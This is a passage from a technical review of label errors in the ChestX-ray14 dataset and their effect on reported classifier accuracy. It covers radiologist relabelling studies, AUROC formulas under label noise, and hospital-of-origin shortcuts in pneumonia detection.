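The CheXNet team's four radiologists also labelled 420 of the images for pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner reports that the original ChestX-ray14 labels had an F1 of 0.288 on those images, while the radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The original labels therefore agreed with the radiologists less well than the radiologists agreed with one another. F1 always lies between precision and sensitivity, so at least one of the two must have been about 0.29 or lower. If the precision was 50 to 60 per cent, as in Oakden-Rayner's own sample, the sensitivity was about 20 per cent, which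 means the labels missed about four in five of the images that the radiologists called pneumonia. This estimate is rough because the 420 images contained far more disease than the full dataset and the four radiologists often disagreed.

The labels can omit findings even if the software processes every report perfectly, because radiologists often leave out what the referring doctor already knows or doesn't need. Oakden-Rayner gives the example of a report that consists only of "no change compared to previous". If a patient had pneumonia on Monday and the radiologist wrote only that on Tuesday, the software would find no disease word in Tuesday's report and label the image No Finding.

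Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, measured how large this effect can be for an enlarged heart. They had radiologists review 2,160 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, along with the reports. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of the X-rays. The software, which used the reports alone, had labelled only 14 of these. In 95 per cent of the missed cases, the original radiologist had not mentioned the heart's size. When the software did assign the label, it was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so a label can have a high positive predictive value even when the software misses nearly every case.

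The labels probably miss a much smaller share of pneumonia cases. An enlarged heart is often a stable condition that everyone treating the patient knows about, while pneumonia is new, needs treatment and may be the reason for the X-ray, so a radiologist who sees it will usually mention it. However, the NIH software discards hedged mentions, so the labels miss some of these cases as well.

### The RSNA relabelling

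Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions, with an average of 10.6 years' experience, marked pneumonia-like opacities for Shih and colleagues' 2018 competition set. They had no clinical information, side views or earlier X-rays. Their instructions were to ignore obvious masses, nodules, collapsed lobes and thin bands of collapsed lung.

The readers first practised on the same 50 images and compared their answers. In one example the team published, most readers marked opacities but two saw nothing suspicious. For the main task, readers drew a box around each suspicious area and rated the probability of pneumonia as low, medium or high. If they saw no such area, they chose "Normal" or "No Opacity/Not Normal", the category for images with some other abnormality.

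Six of the radiologists divided the 30,000 images among themselves, reading 5,000 each. The other 12, all chest specialists, concentrated on 4,527 of the images, so three people read each of those. For about 25,000 images, or 85 per cent of the set, the label depends on a single radiologist's reading.

In the public version of the set, 6,012 of the 26,684 images (22.5 per cent) are positive, according to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*. Shih and colleagues did not report how many of the positives came from the 15,000 images labelled pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation and how many came from the two comparison groups, but they published a file that matches each image to its original in ChestX-ray14, so anyone can work out the breakdown.

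In about half or more of the images labelled pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation, the RSNA readers saw no opacity that they considered likely to be pneumonia. This minimum follows from the totals alone. The public version has 3,316 fewer images than the original 30,000. If all of the missing images had one of those three labels, 11,684 images with those labels would remain. Even if every positive image were among them, only 51 per cent would be positive. The true share without such an opacity is probably larger, since some positives must have come from the other groups.

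This limit applies to the three labels together. At most 1,431 of the 15,000 images (under 10%) have the pneumonia label, so the total would change little whether nearly all or nearly none of those were positive. The limit also doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because a radiologist can correctly use "infiltration" for a shadow that does not suggest pneumonia.

The 4,527 images with three readings show how far the radiologists agreed:

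| Outcome of the three readings | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least two readers chose "Normal" | 1,455 | 32% |
| At least two readers chose "No Opacity/Not Normal" | 1,200 | 27% |
| Readers drew overlapping boxes around an opacity | 1,214 | 27% |
| None of these | 658 | 15% |

A chest specialist with more than ten years' experience reviewed 1,380 of the images (30 per cent), either because the three readers had no majority or because only one of them had marked a particular area. The specialist saw all three readings and decided whether to keep the isolated mark. Fewer images had an opacity that at least two readers marked.

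The team also removed boxes with a low probability of pneumonia from the final version. If an image had only one box and its rating was low, the team relabeled it "No Opacity/Not Normal". The NIH software treats hedged reports similarly. The RSNA labels are a clear improvement in that people made them by looking at the images, but they still depend on a cut-off for how strongly pneumonia is suspected.

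### Google's adjudicated labels

Google has produced two sets of labels for parts of ChestX-ray14 based on the images themselves. The first has adjudicated labels for 4,374 images, 1,962 of them for testing. According to Google Cloud's documentation, three radiologists read each image independently, knowing only the patient's age and the direction of the beam. If they disagreed, they looked again with access to each other's anonymous answers and notes. They repeated this for up to five rounds, and the majority decided if they still disagreed.

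Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, explain that Google kept the discussions anonymous so that a senior or forceful radiologist could not sway the others. The discussions often preserved difficult findings that only one of the three radiologists had noticed at first and that a majority vote would have rejected.

Google chose four findings for this set, for which the X-ray alone is an important first test: collapsed lung, nodules or masses, fractures, and airspace opacity. Pneumonia is not one of them. Airspace opacity, a shadow where something other than air fills the lung, is the closest, but fluid or blood can also cause it.

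The second set does include pneumonia, along with the other 13 findings. It covers the 810 test images from the first set that have a PA view. Five radiologists read each image, and Google picked three of the five at random to set the final label by majority vote, without discussion. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* compares the other two with that majority on the simplest question, whether the image was abnormal at all. The majority judged 578 of the 810 images abnormal. The other two radiologists missed 13 and 19 per cent of those, and flagged 11 and 6 per cent of the images that the majority considered normal. Oakden-Rayner's review depended on one radiologist answering harder questions, so another reader could well have arrived at different figures.

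Neither Google Cloud's documentation nor Steiner and Shetty's article reports how often the new labels matched the original ones. The files for the second set include each radiologist's answers, so researchers with access to them can calculate how often the labels match for pneumonia. The result would be imprecise, because only about ten of the 810 images would have the original pneumonia label if it were as common in this set as in the full dataset. Google did not sample the images at random, so the actual number may differ.

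It is unclear whether researchers can still get the labels. Fytas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the labels are no longer public, citing the study behind the first set. In June 2026, Google Cloud's page still offered both sets to anyone who filled in a form.

### Is the image a better reference than the report?

All of these checks treat a radiologist's reading of the image as correct. This is questionable for pneumonia, because that radiologist lacks the patient history and earlier X-rays that the person who wrote the original report may have had.

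Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, investigated why labels taken from reports differ from labels taken from images. They used 500 X-ray studies from CheXpert, the Stanford dataset. Five radiologists had labelled the images by majority vote without seeing the reports, and another radiologist had labelled the reports without seeing the images. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Averaged over eight common findings, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. The two sets of labels therefore differ even when an expert, rather than software, labels the reports.

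A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found four causes:

- The instructions differed. The report reader marked only the most specific finding, so a report of oedema did not also count as "lung opacity", while the image readers marked both.
- The writer of the report had information that the image readers lacked. One report noted "decreased pulmonary edema", which only makes sense next to an earlier X-ray. On the new image alone, the readers saw no oedema.
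- The report reader saw only the "Impression" section, and some findings appeared only under "Findings".
- Some cases were borderline, and some people made mistakes. One report did not mention fluid around the lung that was visible on the image.

The third cause matters less for ChestX-ray14, because the NIH software searched both sections. The second applies directly to pneumonia. When an infection is clearing, a radiologist who knows the earlier images may write "resolving pneumonia" about a faint shadow that another reader would dismiss. A version of the first cause also applies, because a radiologist who has written "pneumonia" may see no need to add "consolidation".

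For pneumonia, Jain and colleagues counted six studies that were positive only on the image and five that were positive only in the report. They did not calculate an agreement score because fewer than 50 of the 500 images were positive. Comparing totals is a poor test of labels, since the two methods' totals differed by only one even though they disagreed on 11 studies.

Some of the 20 pneumonia images that Oakden-Rayner rejected may therefore have come from patients who did have pneumonia. He accepts that the original labels sometimes drew on information he did not have, particularly for shadows in the lung. But he argues that labels based on the image alone may be more useful for training a classifier, because the classifier has only the image. That is a good argument if the goal is to detect visible signs, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the classifier detects the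 disease.

Radiologists also disagree with one another. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60 per cent of the labels, but they also disagreed with each other on about 20 per cent of the images. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to image quality. The labels may contribute just as much, since two competent radiologists can use different thresholds for the same finding.

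Without clinical information, radiologists may rarely use the word "pneumonia". When Fytas and colleagues had two radiologists read 735 Boston X-rays this way, one marked definite pneumonia in five X-rays and the other in none, while the reports for the same X-rays yielded 36 or 54 cases, depending on which section of the report was used. *CheXpert* (2019) included pneumonia as a label "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to cover images that suggested an infection. The RSNA avoided the problem by asking about opacities instead, but the resulting label is no longer a label for pneumonia.

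A larger panel of radiologists would reduce the effect of one person's mistakes, but it would not correct mistakes they all make. If a patient's pneumonia does not show on the X-ray, as can happen with a weak immune system, five radiologists will agree that the image is normal.

### The likely range of error, and what only clinical data can settle

The best estimate is that 40 to 50 per cent of the positive pneumonia labels are wrong, judged by what a radiologist can see on the public images. Sampling error in Oakden-Rayner's sample widens the range to about 28 to 63 per cent, or between 400 and 900 of the 1,431 images. This wider range accounts only for sampling error. Using a different radiologist, or the original files with their full range of greys, could raise or lower the estimate.

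There is no comparable range for missed pneumonias. The F1 of 0.288 on the Stanford images suggests that the label may miss most cases that radiologists would call pneumonia, but that figure comes from an unusual set of images and a panel whose members often disagreed.

Finding out what share of the labelled patients actually had pneumonia requires evidence from outside the X-ray. A CT scan taken at about the same time shows the lungs in slices, without the heart and ribs in the way, so it could reveal a shadow that the X-ray missed or show that an apparent shadow was only overlapping tissue. CT cannot always distinguish infection from fluid or bleeding, so doctors also consider the patient's symptoms, response to treatment, and tests for the organism in sputum or blood. These tests often find no organism in patients who do have pneumonia.

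ChestX-ray14's public files contain none of this information. The patient number connects a patient's X-rays to one another but not to any medical record, so only the NIH could do such a study. It would have to include images with the pneumonia label and images without it, especially those labelled Infiltration or Consolidation. Until the NIH does this, when a classifier flags an image without the label as pneumonia and the dataset counts a false alarm, we can't tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

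## Does label noise raise or lower the reported accuracy?

Label noise can raise or lower the reported accuracy. When labels are wrong at random, the AUROC drops towards 0.5, because the test counts some of the classifier's correct answers as mistakes. If the wrongly labelled images share a visible feature, however, a classifier can learn that feature, and a test set with the same labelling errors will count the resulting mistakes as correct, which raises the AUROC. The pneumonia label in ChestX-ray14 probably has both kinds of error, in unknown proportions.

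### Errors unrelated to the image

Suppose a classifier would have an AUROC of A against perfect labels. In the test set, a share a of the images labelled positive are truly negative, and a share b of the images labelled negative are truly positive. Suppose also that, among images of the same true class, labelling mistakes are unrelated to how the image looks, as typing errors would be. An image without pneumonia that is mislabelled positive then looks no more like pneumonia, on average, than one correctly labelled negative.

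The measured AUROC is based on comparing random pairs of a labelled positive and a labelled negative, and each pair can be one of four kinds. The last column uses a = 0.4, b = 0.02 and A = 0.85.

| Labelled positive is truly | Labelled negative is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A | 0.588 × 0.85 = 0.500 |
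| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | 0.5 | 0.012 × 0.5 = 0.006 |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | 0.5 | 0.392 × 0.5 = 0.196 |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − A | 0.008 × 0.15 = 0.001 |

Adding the four products and collecting terms gives:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

In the example, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.35, or about 0.70. Label errors alone lower the score of a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.85 by 0.15, and a perfect classifier would score only 0.79.

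Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove the same formula, arranged slightly differently, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They first show that the balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, moves towards one half in this way. The result for the AUROC follows because the AUROC can be written as an average of balanced errors over many thresholds.

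In the example, 0.4 is Oakden-Rayner's estimate of the share of pneumonia labels that are wrong under the permissive rule, and 0.02 and 0.85 are assumptions. The value of b, 0.02, matters little because missed cases at that rate lower the AUROC by less than 0.01. Nearly all of the loss comes from wrong positive labels.

When a disease is rare, a few labelling mistakes can make a large share of its positive labels wrong. Mislabelling about 570 of the roughly 110,000 images without pneumonia, or 0.5 per cent, would be enough to make 40 per cent of the 1,431 pneumonia labels wrong. A labelling program can therefore be right about almost every image and still sharply lower the measured AUROC.

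Errors of this kind do not change how classifiers rank by AUROC. If one classifier has a true AUROC of 0.85 and another 0.80, they score about 0.70 and 0.67 on the example's labels. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so a researcher needs roughly three times as many test images to detect it. Menon and colleagues also present evidence that the balanced error and the AUROC are essentially the only common measures that preserve the ranking. A classifier tuned for the best F1 on noisy labels may not have the best F1 on correct ones.

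### Errors that follow a visible pattern

The emphysema label in ChestX-ray14 violates the assumption behind the formula because the NIH software gave the same label to two different conditions. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease in which the walls between the air sacs break down. Subcutaneous emphysema is air that has leaked into the tissue under the skin, for instance after an injury or around a chest drain.

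When Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 images labelled emphysema, 86 per cent showed air under the skin instead of diseased lung. The label's positive predictive value was therefore 14 per cent, or 10 per cent under the stricter rule. If those errors were unrelated to the image, a perfect detector of lung emphysema would have an AUC of at most 0.57 on this label. CheXNet's AUC was 0.937, its highest for any of the 14 findings.

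A second formula explains how. Leaving aside missed cases, which have little effect, the measured AUROC is a weighted average:

measured AUROC = (1 − a) × AUROC for the true positives + a × AUROC for the wrong positives

Both AUROCs compare those images with the labelled negatives. If errors are unrelated to the image, the wrong positives look like the negatives, so their AUROC is 0.5, which lowers the average. For emphysema, the wrong positives look very different from the negatives, because air under the skin shows as dark streaks in the soft tissue around the chest and neck.

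A network that recognises air under the skin perfectly but can only guess at lung emphysema would have a measured AUROC of 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 1, or 0.93. A network that recognises lung emphysema perfectly but ignores air under the skin would score 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.5, or 0.57. A developer who compared the two on ChestX-ray14 would choose the first, which cannot detect the disease. The label's positive predictive value of 14 per cent was estimated from only fifty images, but the conclusion would hold even if the true value were 26 per cent, the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The second network would then score only 0.63.

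CheXNet's published score for emphysema does not show how well it recognised each kind. Its successor, CheXNeXt, gives some indication, because the Stanford group tested it on labels from chest specialists. Emphysema was one of the three findings on which it did worse than the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.704 against their 0.911. The labels may not account for the whole drop from CheXNet's 0.937, because the network, the training and the test images had also changed.

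Oakden-Rayner points out that label errors can go undetected when the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels. The network learns to reproduce the errors and scores well on the test set, but its clinical performance is poor. Splitting the data by patient does not help, because the labelling software makes the same mistakes in every part of the data.

Theory offers some reassurance about milder label errors. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of errors that depend on the image as well as the label, a method that learns the best ranking for the noisy labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones, given enough examples. The errors in the NIH emphysema label cannot belong to that class, because the best ranking for that label puts patients with air under the skin near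 the top, while the best ranking for lung emphysema does not.

### Errors in the training labels

The two formulas apply to a finished classifier tested on flawed labels. Wrong training labels can also make the classifier worse. Oakden-Rayner notes in the 2021 thesis that the evidence some researchers have used to argue that deep networks tolerate a lot of label noise mostly concerns random errors. Errors that depend on the class or the image content do more damage, and medicine has many sources of them.

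In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of label noise by deliberately adding errors to the labels. Their cleanest data came from two South Korean hospitals. A chest radiologist with more than 20 years' experience had checked every X-ray against the patient's nearest CT scan. This set had 7,103 normal and 8,680 abnormal images, and the team drew the same number of each from ChestX-ray14 and from Stanford's CheXpert.

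They then switched the labels of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 per cent of the training images and trained a network of CheXNet's design from scratch on each version. Its task was to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, so the study did not measure pneumonia detection. They added no errors to the test labels. The table gives the fall in AUROC compared with training on the labels before any were switched. A minus sign means the AUROC rose, and P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the added errors had no effect.

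| Training labels switched | Fall on the CT-confirmed set | Fall on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 (P = 0.08) | −0.012 (P = 0.74) |
| 2% | 0.097 (P = 0.04) | −0.020 (P = 0.58) |
| 4% | 0.107 (P = 0.02) | −0.041 (P = 0.24) |
| 8% | 0.118 (P = 0.007) | 0.031 (P = 0.37) |
| 16% | 0.197 (P < 0.001) | 0.014 (P = 0.68) |
| 32% | 0.176 (P < 0.001) | 0.111 (P < 0.001) |

On the CT-confirmed images, the fall in performance was statistically significant with 2 per cent or more added label errors. On ChestX-ray14, the fall was not significant with up to 16 per cent added errors but was clear at 32 per cent. Jang and colleagues conclude that the public data seem robust only because they already contain so many errors that a few more make little difference. Their check of the labels supports this. A radiologist read 200 ChestX-ray14 images twice and agreed with the normal-or-abnormal label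 on 67.5 per cent of them the first time and 65 per cent the second.

The first formula suggests another reason, which may add to theirs. The ChestX-ray14 test labels were also noisy, and noise in the test labels shrinks every measured difference. If a third of the labelled positives and a third of the labelled negatives were wrong at random, a true fall of 0.1 would appear as 0.03. The networks trained on ChestX-ray14 may therefore have deteriorated more than the test showed.

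The size of the falls on the Korean data is less certain than their direction, because some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. A fall of 0.08 from switching one label in a hundred is surprisingly large, and the network trained with 32 per cent errors did slightly better than the one trained with 16 per cent. Jang and colleagues trained each network for only 20 passes through the data, acknowledge that this may sometimes have been too few, and call for repeated training runs.

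The percentages do not apply to pneumonia either. Jang and colleagues had nearly equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, so switching 2 per cent of the labels left most labels in each class correct. In ChestX-ray14, switching 2 per cent of the pneumonia labels at random would turn about 2,200 negatives into positives and leave about 1,400 of the original positives. More than 60 per cent of the resulting positives would be wrong, even if every original label had been right.

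*Robust Classification from Noisy Labels* (Gündel, Setio and colleagues, 2021) uses estimates of label error in training. Four radiologists re-read 689 ChestX-ray14 images, one per patient, without seeing the original labels, and settled disagreements in open discussion. The team used 207 of these images to estimate how often the original labels were wrong and kept the other 482 for testing, partly because they thought testing on report-derived labels could be misleading about how a system would perform in diagnosis. The radiologists covered five findings, including consolidation, but not pneumonia, so the estimates cannot be used to correct the pneumonia label.

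### The same X-rays scored against two sets of labels

To measure how labels affect a score, a researcher has to keep the images and classifiers fixed and change only the labels. Fytas and colleagues did this in July 2026 with 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each consisting of a frontal chest X-ray and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or any clinical history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. Each finding therefore had one adjudicated image label and two report-derived labels.

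The main analysis covered the four findings with at least 50 positive cases in one of the label sets. The table shows the agreement between labels, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that treats "uncertain" as halfway between negative and positive. It also shows the average AUROC of 34 models and the correlation between the models' rankings under the two kinds of label, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranges span the results for the two report readers.

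| | Collapsed lung tissue | Consolidation | Lung opacity | Fluid around the lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, two image readers | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Kappa, two report readers | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Kappa, adjudicated image label and report label | 0.23–0.25 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Mean AUROC, image labels | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Mean AUROC, report labels | 0.65–0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.78–0.80 |
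| Ranking correlation, all 34 models | 0.80–0.87 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ranking correlation, 10 fine-tuned models | 0.20–0.21 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.82–0.83 |

Two people who read the same reports almost always agreed on consolidation, but their labels agreed poorly with the adjudicated image labels. Of the 148 positive report labels that could be compared, 93 (63 per cent) were negative on the image. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to the missing patient history. Without it, an image reader often chooses the broader term "lung opacity" for the same shadow. For collapsed lung tissue, the reports instead omitted three quarters of the cases that the image readers found.

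If the adjudicated consolidation labels are correct, a is 0.63 and b is about 0.1, and by the first formula the mean AUROC should fall from 0.77 to about 0.57 on the report labels. It fell only to 0.71, so the disagreements were far from random. Many of the extra positives in the reports must also have looked suspicious to the models, which fits the senior radiologist's explanation.

The choice of labels affected the rankings most among the strongest models. The model with the best AUROC for consolidation on the image labels, 0.90, ranked 13th on the report labels with 0.77. The 12 models ahead of it scored from 0.77 to 0.81, so small differences in AUROC moved models many places. The ranking of all 34 models was fairly stable, partly because the weakest ones did badly on both sets of labels. Averaged over the four findings, the same model ranked first under every set of labels.

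One network's results hint at how a model can adapt to its labeller. It was trained on six public collections, then fine-tuned on about 13,000 other Cambridge X-rays with labels that software had taken from reports. After fine-tuning, its AUROC for consolidation fell from 0.88 to 0.85 on the image labels and rose from 0.75–0.76 to 0.78–0.79 on the report labels. These changes are within the margins of error, and most of the other networks improved on both sets of labels after the same fine-tuning.

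Fytas and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 735 Boston X-rays, this time without a senior radiologist to settle disagreements. They labelled the "Findings" and "Impression" sections of each report separately, and the kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.20 to 0.45, depending on the finding. For consolidation, the 26 models tested averaged 0.70 on the image labels, 0.66 on the Impression labels and 0.63 on the Findings labels. Among the fine-tuned models, the ranking for consolidation on the image labels had no relation to the ranking on the labels from either section of the report.

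Fytas and colleagues do not conclude that one kind of label is better, because the two test different things. The AUROC was usually higher on the image labels, but that may overstate the usefulness of models that recognise visible signs without helping doctors decide what caused them.

Pneumonia was too rare for the main analysis, as only nine of the 650 adjudicated image labels were positive for it. Two people labelled the same reports, and one found a single case of pneumonia while the other found 11.

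### Which kind of error affects the pneumonia label?

Random errors alone do not explain the pneumonia scores well. If 40 per cent of the positive labels were wrong at random and b were 0.02, CheXNet's AUROC of 0.768 would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.96, which is hard to believe because CheXNeXt reached 0.851 on labels from chest specialists. If half of the positive labels were wrong at random, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.75, which CheXNet exceeded.

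The evidence is inconclusive. Oakden-Rayner's sample is also consistent with an error rate of 28 per cent, in which case CheXNet's true AUROC would be a more plausible 0.88. The three networks that Strick and colleagues trained scored between 0.656 and 0.740, below the limit of 0.75.

A mixture of the two kinds of error fits CheXNet's score more easily. Some wrong positives probably show a shadow with another cause, such as fluid in the lung, and a classifier would rightly score these above clear lungs. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.85 for real pneumonia and 0.65 (an invented figure) for the wrong positives. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the second formula gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 0.77, which is very close to CheXNet's score.

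The reported score in this example is 0.08 too low, whereas random errors would make it 0.15 too low. Label noise would raise the score only if the images wrongly labeled as pneumonia were easier to pick out than real pneumonia, as is the case for emphysema. This could happen if radiologists tended to write "pneumonia" for patients whose X-rays are distinctive for some other reason.

The overlap between "pneumonia", "infiltration" and "consolidation" also lowers the AUROC, because a classifier that gives two similar shadows the same high score loses credit when only one of the two reports uses the word "pneumonia".

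Two measurements would help settle this question. One is the share of the 20 rejected pneumonia images that showed some other shadow, which Oakden-Rayner did not record. The other, which would be more useful, is the accuracy of one pneumonia classifier on a random sample of ChestX-ray14 images, scored against both the original labels and labels from a panel of radiologists. The sample would have to be large, because 1,000 random images would contain only about 13 with the pneumonia label.

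## How do text markers and the hospital of origin reveal the label?

Shortcuts arise most easily when researchers pool X-rays from two hospitals and pneumonia is far more common in one of them. A network can recognise the hospital from side markers, image borders and differences between X-ray machines, and use it to predict the label. ChestX-ray14 comes from a single hospital, so this shortcut mainly affects studies that combine it with other datasets.

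### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues compared X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient-care network. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on nine findings that the hospitals had in common, although their study concerned only pneumonia. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images so that no patient appeared in more than one set. They used the 3,807 Indiana images, 39 of them positive for pneumonia, only for external testing.

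The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's 42,396 images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. Part of the difference is real, since most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

The labelling rules also differed. The Mount Sinai team trained software on 405 hand-labelled reports and counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility. The NIH software discards such hedged mentions, so the same report could produce a positive label at Mount Sinai and a negative one at the NIH. On 122 held-back reports, the Mount Sinai software found 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and correctly labelled 74 of the other 81 as negative, according to the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning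 models* (2018).

The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. After a reviewer's comments, they added a comparison that ignores the image and scores each X-ray by its hospital's average pneumonia rate. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia. Three of the values are 0.5 because this comparison gives every image from the same hospital the same score.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
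|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None, hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The extra training data barely changed its accuracy within either hospital.

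The pooled test also exaggerated how useful the network would be for screening. When the team set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of pneumonias in the pooled images, the network correctly classified 71 per cent of the negatives. When they set a separate threshold for each hospital in the same way, it correctly classified 23 per cent of the negatives at the NIH and 45 per cent at Mount Sinai.

At Indiana the pooled network scored 0.815, significantly below its 0.931 on the pooled images (P = 0.001). It still scored highest of the three networks there, so pooling may have improved performance at a new hospital even though it inflated the internal score. With only 39 positive images, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, which is too wide to establish whether pooling helped.

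### Why sorting by hospital scores 0.86

The published counts are enough to reproduce the result. Mount Sinai has 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images (91 per cent), and the NIH has 110,767 of the 138,648 negatives (80 per cent). If one positive and one negative are drawn at random, the positive therefore comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH in 0.915 × 0.799, or 73 per cent, of pairs. Ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images orders all of those pairs correctly. Pairs from the same hospital are tied, and the order is wrong only in the rare case of an NIH positive and a Mount Sinai negative.

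The last two columns of this table show how much each kind of pair adds to the AUROC. The second-to-last column is for sorting by hospital alone, and the last is for a network that also ranks images within each hospital as accurately as the pooled network did.

| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Hospital alone | Hospital plus ranking within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.731 |
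| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 0.092 | 0.148 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.857 | 0.929 |

The first total is close to the reported 0.861. The small gap probably arises because the proportions in the test images differ slightly from those in the full data. The second total almost matches the pooled network's 0.931. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, but was otherwise no better than the one Zech and colleagues trained, would score very close to what they reported.

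Not all of that is a learned shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned to tell the two hospitals apart, yet its pooled score of 0.862 implies that it ranked a Mount Sinai positive above an NIH negative in roughly nine pairs out of ten. For the network trained only on NIH images, the figure is about eight in ten. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so some of these pairs are legitimately easy to rank. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

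The same reasoning gives a short formula for any yes-or-no cue, such as a hospital, a ward or a printed word:

AUROC of the cue alone = 0.5 + ½ × (share of positives with the cue − share of negatives with the cue)

Predicting pneumonia only from whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai gives an AUC of 0.5 + ½ × (0.915 − 0.201), or 0.857, where 0.915 and 0.201 are the shares of positives and negatives from that hospital. A cue that is equally common among positives and negatives has an AUC of 0.5, even if a network can easily detect it.

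### How a network recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the image. It correctly identified it for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95 per cent), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

To find out which parts of the image the network used to identify the hospital, the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a seven-by-seven grid, matching the resolution of the network's last layer of filters. For each cell, they calculated how strongly it alone indicated that the image came from the NIH. The strongest indicators included the corners and the metal token that radiographers place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token's shape is enough to identify the hospital.

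Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. Each cell draws on neighbouring parts of the image, so the map shows only roughly where the evidence is, but signs of the hospital evidently appear across most of the image. Zech and colleagues suggest that these signs come from differences in how staff take the images and how software processes and compresses them.

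### Changing the prevalence on purpose

A network that can recognise a hospital may not use that ability to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall prevalence of 5 per cent, equal for men and women, but the team varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below comes from the formula above, and the last two are the team's measurements.

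| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled score rose with the imbalance whichever hospital had the higher pneumonia rate, so sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain the increase. Only the network trained on balanced data scored about the same on the pooled images as on those from Indiana.

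The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, which suggests that learning the shortcut made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia. That evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals at Indiana overlap, with 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the network trained on the most extreme Mount Sinai set. The team also tested only whether each network's pooled and Indiana scores differed, and did not compare the networks with one another at Indiana.

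### Pooling ChestX-ray14 with other public datasets

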